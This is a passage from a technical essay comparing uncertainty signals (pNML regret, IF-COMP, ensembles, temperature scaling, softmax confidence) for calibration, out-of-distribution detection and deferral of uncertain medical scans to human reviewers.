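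The table shows the ECE for the median corrupted test set. For images, it also shows the ECE for the corrupted test set at the 75th percentile, where calibration is worse.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
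| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

The ensemble's advantage on images was largest under the strongest shift. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Extra weights alone don't explain it, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong shift.

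The exception was MNIST, where a variational Bayesian method from the same family as Bayes by Backprop did best, but that method was hard to get working on larger datasets. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect their ranking elsewhere. ACNML's success on rotated digits is therefore weaker evidence than its success on corrupted photographs.

Later work supports ensembles on corrupted photographs, but their calibration there is still poor enough that a method could beat them and remain badly calibrated. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, Zamyatin and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.323 for a single ResNet-18, 0.251 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.206 for a deep ensemble. On clean images the figures were 0.034, 0.021 and 0.007. The ensemble was right on 57.5% of the severely corrupted images, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average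 confidence was close to 78%.

Results for other kinds of data are more mixed. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested regression on two tabular datasets under shift. The deep ensemble had the best log loss, but a single model was better calibrated on one of the datasets. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), on automatic sleep-stage scoring, calls it unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift. It cites one finding that a more accurate approximation to the Bayesian posterior is not necessarily more robust, and another that adding local Bayesian uncertainty to an ensemble can help on unfamiliar data but hurt on familiar data.

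None of these later studies appears to have included a pNML method, and neither did Roschewitz and colleagues, who used real shifts such as new scanners. They found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Zhou and Levine trained their networks from scratch, as did Ng and colleagues, so pNML may have less overconfidence to correct in the models that hospitals now use than in those networks.

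### How much is uniform caution?

When a model is overconfident in every group, ECE has a simple form. The gaps all have the same sign, so they add up to

ECE = average confidence − accuracy.

Any method that lowers average confidence by the right amount then gets a low ECE, regardless of which predictions it makes less confident. On severely corrupted images, average confidence matters so much that giving every label the same probability can improve the log loss. The single network tested by Zamyatin and colleagues classified 56% of those images correctly, but its average log loss was 2.55 nats. Giving each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1 would have reduced the loss to 2.30 nats.

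Temperature scaling is the simplest form of uniform caution. In the 2019 figures, a temperature fitted to clean images achieved 87% of the ensemble's improvement over softmax confidence on the median corrupted version of CIFAR-10 (a reduction of 0.078 out of 0.090), and 61% at the 75th percentile. The shares were lower on ImageNet, at 43% and 32%, and on the advertising data temperature scaling made calibration worse. It also did not help in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

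Fitting a temperature to clean images uses no information about the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues supplied some by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. For single models, this gave the most consistent calibration under shift across their eight tasks, and it was at least as good as a method designed for shifted data. However, it worsened calibration on familiar images on several tasks.

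One temperature cannot calibrate a model on both clean and corrupted data if each needs a different correction. The single network in Zamyatin and colleagues' tests was about 97.5% confident and 94% accurate on clean images, and about 88% confident and 56% accurate on the most corrupted ones. If a two-label model always reported those average confidences, lowering 88% to 56% would require a temperature of about 8.3. The same temperature would lower its confidence on clean images to about 61%, far below the 94% accuracy.

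pNML offers caution that varies with the input. Suppose the X-ray model gives two scans the same probabilities, 0.9 for "disease" and 0.1 for "no finding". Temperature scaling must treat the scans alike. IF-COMP also considers how easily the model could learn each label. If the influence terms are 0.02 and 1.62 for an unusual scan, the corrected probability of disease is 0.78, as calculated earlier. If they are a tenth as large for a typical scan, it is

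0.9 × 1.002 / (0.9 × 1.002 + 0.1 × 1.162) = 0.89.

Ng and colleagues separated the two kinds of caution by setting α to zero, which removes the influence terms and leaves only the temperature. They did not retune α for each temperature, but the influence terms consistently lowered the ECE at every severity across a range of temperatures. This is the best evidence that IF-COMP's gain is more than uniform caution. It does not explain IF-COMP's lead over the ensemble, which had no temperature tuned on distorted images. A fair comparison would give the ensemble the same tuning set. That might not close the gap, since Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding textures to the calibration data often made ensembles worse calibrated under shift.

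Other methods that lower confidence more for some inputs than for others have had mixed results. Roschewitz and colleagues tested density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's embedding lies from those of known images. It helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners, made little difference on chest X-rays, and worsened some results on tissue slides. In *Beyond Accuracy*, replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty typically grows away from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud without much change in accuracy. But when Ovadia and colleagues used a Gaussian process as the last layer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it did no better than last-layer methods that had not improved on softmax confidence. IF-COMP's advantage on artificial corruptions might not carry over to a new scanner.

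### Low calibration error and a good trigger

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 scans from a new scanner, half of which show disease. Model A always gives disease a probability of 50% and is right half the time. Model B is 95% confident on 600 of the scans and right on 90% of them. On the other 400, it is 80% confident and right on 50%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
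| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Errors left after deferring the 400 least confident scans | 300 | 60 |

With model A, the hospital has to pick the 400 scans at random. Model B is far more useful, even though it is overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues note that any model that reports only the overall frequency of each label is, like model A, calibrated but uninformative.

The Brier score ranks the two models correctly because it also measures how well a model separates its cases. With two labels, the average squared error in a group with confidence c and accuracy a is

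(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the calibration error, and the second is smallest when the group is almost all right or almost all wrong. Because the first term is squared, removing an overconfidence of 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.04. Lowering confidence uniformly could therefore be enough to produce the much lower ECE and only slightly better Brier score that Zhou and Levine found on severe corruptions.

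Unlike model A, ACNML made predictions on blurred photographs that covered a wide range of confidence, and the confident ones were right more often. Its confidence therefore carries some information about which cases to defer. But a wide range does not show that ACNML ranks the cases any better than the network it started from. If it lowered every confidence without changing their order, the same cases would still go to the radiologist. Neither pNML paper reports how many errors remain after deferral, and for the corrupted photographs Ng and colleagues report ECE and accuracy but no Brier score.

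Ovadia and colleagues examined this for the older methods by measuring accuracy on the predictions above each confidence threshold. Ensembles generally gave the best results, but even their high-confidence predictions were not always reliable. In one test, networks trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA received a mixture of those classes and 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

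## Does it recognise inputs unlike its training data?

If a knee X-ray reaches the chest model by mistake, neither of the model's labels makes sense, so calibrated probabilities don't help. The scan needs to get a higher uncertainty score than ordinary chest scans so the trigger refers it to a radiologist. Researchers test this by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and measuring how well a score ranks the unfamiliar ones first. pNML scores often do much better than softmax confidence in these tests, but the results depend heavily on the network and its training data, and the IF-COMP version is only average on CIFAR-100.

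### Last-layer pNML on 74 pairs of datasets

Bibas and colleagues tested the last-layer formula on 74 pairs of datasets, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar set. The familiar sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a 30-class part of ImageNet. The unfamiliar sets included iSUN and LSUN (photographs of scenes) and images of random noise. They also combined the regret with existing detectors, including Gram, which compares the network's activations with those of training images that have the same predicted label.

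The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for two networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | pNML regret | Gram | Gram with pNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | iSUN | 69.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 80.1 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| DenseNet | Gaussian noise | 30.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-34 | iSUN | 75.7 | 83.0 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
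| ResNet-34 | LSUN, cropped | 75.5 | 83.1 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-34 | Gaussian noise | 45.0 | 86.5 | 100 | 100 |

The regret beat softmax confidence in every row. The two noise results below 50 mean that the networks were usually more confident about noise than about real photographs.

The size of the gain depended on the network. With the threshold set to defer 5% of the familiar images, softmax confidence catches 14.8% of the iSUN images on DenseNet, and the regret catches 81.2%. On ResNet-34, the figures are 16.6% and 26.1%, so the regret still misses almost three-quarters of the iSUN images.

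Gram was usually a better detector than the regret. Across the 25 DenseNet pairs, the regret alone had a higher AUROC on three, tied on four and had a lower one on 18. Adding the regret to Gram improved the AUROC by at most 3.1 points on DenseNet, partly because Gram was already close to 100 on most pairs. The two scores catch somewhat different images. On the cropped LSUN images, the regret flagged 473 that Gram missed, and Gram flagged 76 that the regret missed. Adding the regret to Energy, a method that trains the network with extra unfamiliar images, produced larger gains. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it raised Energy's AUROC on iSUN from 78.4 to 93.6.

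Bibas also tested a version closer to the original definition of pNML, which retrains the last layer for every possible label. With the threshold set so that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly accepted 10% of the unfamiliar LSUN images, this version accepted and correctly classified 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. The figure was 44% with softmax confidence and 67% with the best of five other methods. The comparison may overstate pNML's advantage, because four of those five methods used photographs of celebrities' faces as their examples of unfamiliar images, and faces may be poor preparation for recognising LSUN's scenes, such as bridges and bedrooms, as unfamiliar. Retraining is also slow, taking 26 seconds per image with 100 labels.

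### Why a confident network lowers the score

In the last-layer formula, the regret depends only on the softmax probabilities and on s = h/(1 + h), where h is the leverage of the image's embedding. The average leverage of the training images is the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of images. With 512 dimensions and 50,000 images, it is about 0.01, so an image with h = 1 has about 100 times the average.

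At h = 1, s is 0.5. If the network gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each, each label contributes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5^0.5 × 0.5) = 0.586

to K, and the regret is ln 1.17, or 0.158 nats. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the contributions are 0.999 and 0.031, and the regret is 0.029 nats. The embedding is equally unusual in both cases, but the network's confidence lowers the score by about four-fifths.

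This can put cases in the wrong order. Suppose an ordinary chest scan has a leverage of only 0.1, but the model gives each of its two labels a probability of 50%. The scan's regret is 0.031 nats, slightly above that of the unusual scan on which the model is 99.9% confident. If the radiologist has time for one more scan, the trigger sends the ordinary one.

Enough leverage can outweigh the confidence. A label with a small probability p contributes about

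1 / (1 + p^(−1/(1+h)))

to K. If h is fixed and p shrinks, this falls towards 0. If p is fixed and h grows, it rises towards 1/2. The table gives the regret in nats for two labels.

| Softmax confidence | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 100 | Limit as s approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| 99.9% | 0.029 | 0.182 | 0.394 | 0.405 |
| 99.9999% | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.382 | 0.405 |

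With two labels, the regret reaches about 0.24 nats when 1 + h equals ln(1/p). That requires a leverage of about 6 when p is one in a thousand, and about 13 when p is one in a million. The required leverage grows slowly as the network becomes more confident, but both values are hundreds of times the average in the example above.

The last column shows the exception to Bibas and colleagues' remark that the regret is zero when the network is certain. In an uncovered direction, the certain label contributes 1 and every other label contributes 1/2, so with C labels the regret is

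ln(1 + (C − 1)/2),

which is 0.41 nats for two labels and 3.92 for 100. (The paper prints the contribution as 1/(2 − p²), which does not follow from its formula but gives the same result when every p is 0 or 1.) The remark does hold for any fixed, finite leverage. It therefore describes a real weakness for inputs that are unusual but not wholly outside the directions the training data cover.

Bibas and colleagues scale all embeddings to equal length. Otherwise, shorter embeddings would also lower the score. For example, halving the length of an embedding with a leverage of 4 would reduce its leverage to 1, and at 99.9% confidence its regret would fall from 0.182 to 0.029 nats.

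### Near and far shift

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for these detectors, divides unfamiliar datasets into near and far. Near datasets contain new classes but look similar to the training images, while far datasets also have an obviously different style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For a model trained on chest scans, a scan showing a disease absent from its training data would be near, and a holiday photograph would be far. The 74 pairs included versions of TinyImageNet, but none combined CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 in either order.

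Ng and colleagues ran IF-COMP on OpenOOD and compared it with the benchmark's 20 other methods. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for some of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Largest raw output | 87.52 | 91.10 | 81.05 | 79.67 |
| Distance to nearest training embeddings | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 |
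| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.80 | 92.20 | 80.15 | 82.92 |
| IF-COMP | 92.23 | 95.63 | 79.40 | 79.41 |

IF-COMP ranked first of the 21 methods on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On MNIST it scored 99.40 on near shift and 99.97 on far shift. On CIFAR-100 it ranked in the middle, doing slightly worse than softmax confidence on near shift and only slightly better on far shift.

Several things could explain the drop. One is that the task is harder for every method in the table, because a network with 100 classes is more likely to have one that resembles the new image. CIFAR-10's trucks, for example, look much like CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. But IF-COMP lost 13 points on near shift while softmax confidence lost 8, so the harder task may not explain all of IF-COMP's drop.

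A network with more classes also tends to be unsure about more of its familiar images. Those images get a high regret at low leverage, like the ordinary chest scan above, and rank alongside the unfamiliar ones. A third possible reason is that the training data cover more directions, so an unfamiliar image is less likely to stand out by its direction. Bibas and colleagues found that the embeddings of SVHN varied mainly along about 50 directions, beyond which the variation dropped roughly a thousandfold. The variation was spread more evenly for CIFAR-10, and more evenly still for CIFAR-100.

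The temperature may also have contributed. Ng and colleagues did not scale the network's outputs for CIFAR-100. The unscaled estimate may have added little to softmax confidence there, as it added little to the log loss in their search for mislabelled images.

The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested a detector with no settings to tune. Its average AUROC was 80.8 on CIFAR-100 but 89.1 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The networks and unfamiliar datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class count, but it shows that detection can work well with many classes.

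### Does tuning inflate the results?

Ng and colleagues chose IF-COMP's temperature using unfamiliar images from OpenOOD's validation set. These images share no classes with the test images, but the chosen temperature could still favour the kinds of unfamiliar image in the benchmark.

Lee and Kang measured this effect for other detectors. They fitted each detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. They then fitted it only on other unfamiliar datasets and repeated the test. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector that read the whole embedding scored 94.5 in the first test and 74.7 in the second, below the 80.8 scored by the detector with nothing to tune. The linear detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets rather than unfamiliarity in general.

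Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set. This is reassuring for IF-COMP, which tunes only its temperature for this task. But they tuned a different constant, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while IF-COMP's best results on photographs were on CIFAR-10.

### An independent test

The pNML results so far come from researchers who were proposing the methods. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores, including last-layer pNML. It used networks trained on four sets of small photographs and sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups. For each combination, it identified the scores that were statistically tied with the best.

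On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, pNML was not regularly among the best-performing scores for near, middle or far shift. Scores based on raw outputs did best on near shift, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the shift grew. On vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained models, pNML was among the leading scores for near and far shift, but another method dominated on middle shift. Many current image classifiers start from pretrained models, so the vision transformer results may be more relevant to a hospital buying a classifier now.

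Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these differences to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the embeddings of each class gather tightly around one point, and these points are spaced evenly. The VGG-13 networks were much closer to this state than the transformers. Across the networks, the ranking of the scores correlated with the degree of collapse, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not claim that collapse causes the differences.

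Filtering the embeddings also helped pNML on the convolutional networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the training embeddings varied most, both for pNML and for the other scores that benefited, and pNML joined the leading group in two more cases. This may be because leverage greatly magnifies small movements along directions in which the training data hardly vary, and some of those movements are noise.

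### Where the leading detectors stand

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later version of the benchmark that covers 40 methods, found that no detector was consistently best across its four main tests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but declined when advanced training recipes pushed accuracy higher. A vendor's update could therefore make the X-ray model more accurate on chest scans but worse at noticing a knee, so a hospital should retest the trigger after every update.

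The strongest detectors on ImageNet currently use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks. Versions of this distance called Mahalanobis++, which also scale the embeddings to equal length, had the lowest miss rate on six of the networks. The paper did not test pNML.

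Leverage is closely related to this distance, since both scale an embedding by how much the training data vary in each direction. But leverage is measured from zero, not from the nearest class average, so it can be low even for an embedding that falls between classes. Suppose two equally large classes have embeddings clustered tightly at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An embedding halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), has the same leverage as a typical member of either class, though it is far from both. Its regret would be higher than theirs only if its softmax probabilities were less certain.

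Rozumnyi and colleagues also show how much a detector's success depends on the test. They collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which was originally labelled an electric ray. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the best detector missed on EVA02-L, one of the strongest networks, with the threshold set to defer 5% of the familiar images.

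| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set that researchers checked for stray familiar classes | 16.9% |
| Mislabelled images from ImageNet itself | 65.0% |

The lowest miss rate on the mislabelled images across the eight networks was 64.4%. A detector that catches nearly every photograph of a plant may therefore miss most images that people mistook for a known class.

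### When unfamiliar inputs share familiar features

The earlier layers of a classifier learn to keep what separates its labels and may discard everything else. A model trained on human chest scans may discard the difference between a human chest and a dog's, because that difference doesn't help separate its labels. If a human scan and a dog scan end up with the same embedding, they get the same softmax probabilities and leverage, and therefore the same last-layer regret. Any other score calculated only from that embedding will also be the same, so if the human scan gets a low score, the dog scan does too.

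IF-COMP might still distinguish the two scans, because it uses gradients from all layers, and those depend on activations before the shared embedding. Ng and colleagues did not test this case. Retraining the last layer for each label, as Bibas did, would not distinguish them, because that layer would receive the same input for both scans.

Sometimes the embedding contains the difference but the detector does not use it. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, which can compare an image with names outside the 1,000 classes. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model missed only 6.0% of the images. With names generated by a language model, the lowest miss rate was about 51%. Using this approach with a chest model would require a list of the kinds of wrong scan it might receive.

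## Does deferring the high-scoring cases remove the errors?

A trigger that defers every knee X-ray is of limited use if the model still handles most of the chest scans it misreads. The direct test is to defer the highest-scoring cases and count the errors among the rest. Bibas and colleagues did this with Deep pNML on CIFAR-10, and deferring about 30% of the images removed roughly 90% of the errors. But they didn't run the same test on any other signal, and in broader comparisons of other signals, plain softmax confidence has been hard to beat.

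### The threshold test on CIFAR-10

Bibas and colleagues computed the regret of all 10,000 test images and measured the network's accuracy on those whose regret was below a limit. About 70% of the images fell below a limit of 0.76 bits (K = 1.7), and the network classified 99% of those correctly, compared with 91.8% of all images.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 816 | 8.2% |
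| Kept | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| Deferred | 3,000 | 746 | 25% |

A human reviewer would therefore find that the model was wrong on about a quarter of the deferred images. Deferring 3,000 images at random would have caught only about 245 errors, while a perfect ranking would have caught all 816 in 816 reviews. The 99% figure is rounded, but a true value of 98.5% or 99.5% would only change the share of errors among the deferred images to 24% or 26%.

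Ranking by regret worked almost as well for the ordinary network before fine-tuning. The two versions have nearly identical accuracy, so they probably make mostly the same errors. A hospital could therefore keep its existing model's labels and use regret only to decide which scans to hand over.

The experiment did not rank the images by softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement or any Bayesian score, so we can't tell from it whether the regret was worth computing. A rough estimate suggests that softmax confidence might have done as well. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that softmax confidence separated errors from correct labels with an AUROC of 0.937 on another CIFAR-10 network. If the scores of right and wrong images follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to catching 93% of the errors while deferring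 25% of the correctly labelled images. In the Deep pNML test, the regret caught 91% of the errors while deferring the same share of correctly labelled images.

Bibas's later test on familiar and unfamiliar images, which retrained the last layer for each label, doesn't fill this gap. It measured the share of familiar images that the network accepted and classified correctly, but not the share it accepted and misclassified. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and a threshold that let through 10% of the unfamiliar LSUN scenes, the network accepted and correctly classified 67% of familiar images using the regret and 33% using softmax confidence. The network misclassifies 21% of familiar images, and any number of those could have passed the threshold, so with the regret, accuracy on the accepted familiar images could be anywhere from 76% to 100%.

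The regret should be worst at detecting errors that come from ambiguity, as with the coin. Bibas plotted it for a small classifier of iris flowers whose classes overlap. The classifier's probability was below 0.7 everywhere, but the regret was small around the training data, even where the labels were mixed. CIFAR-10 consists mostly of clear photographs, so its test images probably include few ambiguous ones.

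### Referring eye scans to a doctor

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested the rival signals more realistically in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 American retina photographs to detect sight-threatening disease. They then ranked new photographs by the entropy of the average prediction, referred the most uncertain ones to an imagined expert, and measured accuracy on the rest. With two labels and a single network, softmax confidence gives the same ranking.

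They tested the networks on additional American photographs and on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment and from a different patient population. The table converts the networks' accuracies into errors per 1,000 photographs, before and after referring half of the photographs. Mean-field variational inference is the family of methods that includes Bayes by Backprop.

| Method | US, before | US, after | India, before | India, after |
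|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 114 | 21 | 138 | 62 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91 | 13 | 132 | 60 |
| Ensemble of three | 97 | 14 | 125 | 38 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 143 | 28 | 159 | 40 |

Referring half the photographs at random would leave about half the errors. On the American photographs, every method in the table left less than a fifth. On the Indian photographs, the single network and dropout left 45%, so choosing by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing at random. When the single network referred 70% of the Indian photographs, its error rate on the rest was 14.6%, higher than the 13.8% it had with no referral.

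A clinic that checked only AUROC, the usual measure of diagnostic performance, would have expected referral to work. The AUROC for separating diseased eyes from healthy ones was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones (0.92 versus 0.87 for the single network).

The ranking of methods also depended on the shift. In another test, Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of these cases, while the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Mean-field variational inference, which left the smallest share of errors on the Indian photographs, did worse than the single network on this test and made many of its errors with low uncertainty.

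*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that sent an image to a radiologist if five networks disagreed or if their average probability of cancer was neither high nor low. On images from the original dataset, the policy referred 31% and recommended against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules. The eye-screening network had remained confident in many of its errors when the data shifted, but this policy referred far more images. With the same thresholds, it referred 84% of an outside dataset.

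### Softmax confidence is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues compared signals from several research fields on six image datasets. The tests included familiar images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes, and new classes. They scored each signal by its average selective risk, which depends on how many errors occur as well as how well the signal ranks them. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout but not deep ensembles or pNML.

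The table shows the average selective risk of two signals on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance was a leading method for detecting unfamiliar images at the time.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |

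The distance helps only when the images show new classes. On new subclasses, where one of the model's labels is still correct, it leaves more than twice as many errors.

For small updates, the approximate pNML regret is proportional to expected information gain, the mutual information between a label and the model's weights. Jaeger and colleagues computed this quantity with dropout and compared it with the average softmax confidence of the same dropout networks. On a convolutional network, information gain had a higher average selective risk than average confidence, at 7.7% against 6.7% on familiar CIFAR-100 images and 8.8% against 8.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It also showed no clear advantage on new classes, where a measure of missing knowledge should do best. Sadib and colleagues also found that mutual information ranked errors less well than uncertainty based on softmax confidence.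 The regret might do better with a better approximation than dropout, but these results give no reason to assume so.

Rounding may also have made softmax confidence look worse than it is in some comparisons. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident network produces many that round to exactly 1, which leaves those cases in arbitrary order. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC for errors from 0.949 to 0.859 on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Using 64 bits largely removes the problem.

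Studies from 2026 mostly support the earlier result, but they identify cases where another signal helps. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse than softmax confidence at predicting errors. They argue that these detectors mostly capture information about how the classes are separated, which the softmax output already contains.

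Their own method, CANARY, discards the 512 directions in which the training embeddings vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new image to training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with softmax confidence. The combined score ranked errors at least as well as softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The gains were largest where softmax confidence ranked errors poorly. For example, of two versions of the same transformer, the one whose softmax confidence ranked errors less well gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08.

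The benefit depended partly on comparing an image with its predicted class. When Shin and Kim instead measured distance from the whole training set, the benefit shrank on photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and for one network the measure made results worse. The last-layer pNML formula also measures leverage against the whole training set, so it may have the same weakness, though Shin and Kim did not test it.

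Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as rotation or blur. On clean images, this test ranked errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. The test did worse because a small change can flip a label only if the two largest outputs are already close, and softmax confidence largely reflects that gap. Among images with similar gaps, how far the outputs moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. The test did help with noisy images, where softmax confidence was misleading, but the gain did not carry over to other kinds of shift.

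The same question applies to last-layer pNML, whose score, the regret, depends only on the softmax probabilities and the leverage. If leverage is unrelated to errors among images with the same softmax output, the regret cannot rank errors better than the best score based on softmax alone. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares confidence with distance in the embedding, cites benchmarks in which the result depended on both the classifier and the signal. A hospital therefore has to check on its own model whether deferring the high-scoring cases removes the errors.

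### Unfamiliar inputs and errors are different targets

Suppose a model labels 1,000 chest scans and makes 45 errors on the 900 from a familiar scanner and 20 on the 100 from a new one. A perfect detector of the new scanner would defer 100 scans and catch 20 of the 65 errors, while a perfect error detector would defer only the 65 mislabeled scans. A benchmark for unfamiliar inputs would give the scanner detector a perfect score, even though 80 of its deferrals were unnecessary and it missed 45 errors. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are the same goal only when the model has no correct label to give, as when a chest model receives a knee scan.

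Softmax confidence can also fail when an input belongs to a new class. Suppose a model is trained only on tumours and scars. One scan has a 27% chance of showing a tumour, a 3% chance of a scar and a 70% chance of a disease absent from the training data. The model has to divide all the probability between its two labels, so even if it gets their relative odds right, it reports a 90% chance of a tumour. Another scan has a 60% chance of a tumour and a 40% chance of a scar. A system that uses softmax confidence defers the second scan before the first, although the model is wrong on 73% of scans like the first and only 40% of scans like the second.

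Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for handling both problems. Let e be the chance that the model's label is wrong if the scan is familiar. Let r be the density ratio, which is how common scans like this one are among unfamiliar inputs, divided by how common they are among familiar ones. The rule is to defer when

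a × e + b × r > c,

where a is the weight on mislabelling a familiar scan, b the weight on keeping an unfamiliar one, and c the weight on deferring a familiar one. These weights also reflect how often unfamiliar scans arrive.

The proof compares the loss from keeping scans of a given kind with the loss from deferring them. If P is their density among familiar inputs and Q their density among unfamiliar ones, keeping them adds aeP + bQ to the total loss and deferring them adds cP. Dividing both by P gives the rule, since r = Q/P. If b is 0, this is Chow's rule, and the model defers whenever the chance of error exceeds c/a. If a is 0, the model defers whenever r exceeds c/b, which is pure novelty rejection.

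With a = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, Chow's rule alone would defer scans with more than a 10% chance of error, and novelty rejection alone would defer scans with r above 0.5. Neither rule would defer a scan with a 6% chance of error and r = 0.25, but its combined score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above c, so the model should defer it.

When leverage is low, the last-layer regret is roughly the product of the two kinds of evidence, so it is small if either is close to zero. Narasimhan and colleagues criticize an earlier method, SIRC, for multiplying its two scores when the optimal rule adds them, and the same objection applies here.

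For example, a familiar but ambiguous scan, with softmax probabilities of 50% for each of two classes and a leverage of 0.01, has a regret of 0.003 nats. An unusual scan with 90% confidence and a leverage of 1 has a regret of 0.152 nats, about 44 times higher, so the trigger defers the unusual scan. But if the model is as accurate on unusual scans as its confidence suggests, it will be wrong on half of the scans like the first and a tenth of those like the second. Adding the regret to the softmax error probability, with suitable weights, would give both kinds of scan a high score.

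The rule's performance depends on the quality of the scores it adds. Narasimhan and colleagues tested versions of their rule that used existing scores in place of e and r. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, one version had an average weighted loss of 0.204, compared with 0.318 for softmax confidence. With photographs of textures as the unfamiliar data, the same version had a loss of 0.461, compared with 0.350 for softmax confidence. On ImageNet it had the lowest loss on five of eight unfamiliar datasets and a higher loss than softmax confidence on the other three.

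### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare pNML, an ensemble and a Bayesian approximation on the same risk-coverage plot. The retinopathy data would suit this comparison because they include a real distribution shift and already have results for several of the competing methods. They also have only two labels, so IF-COMP would need only two gradients per image.

The experiment would train one network on the American photographs and compute these scores for every test image:

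- softmax confidence, with 64-bit numbers
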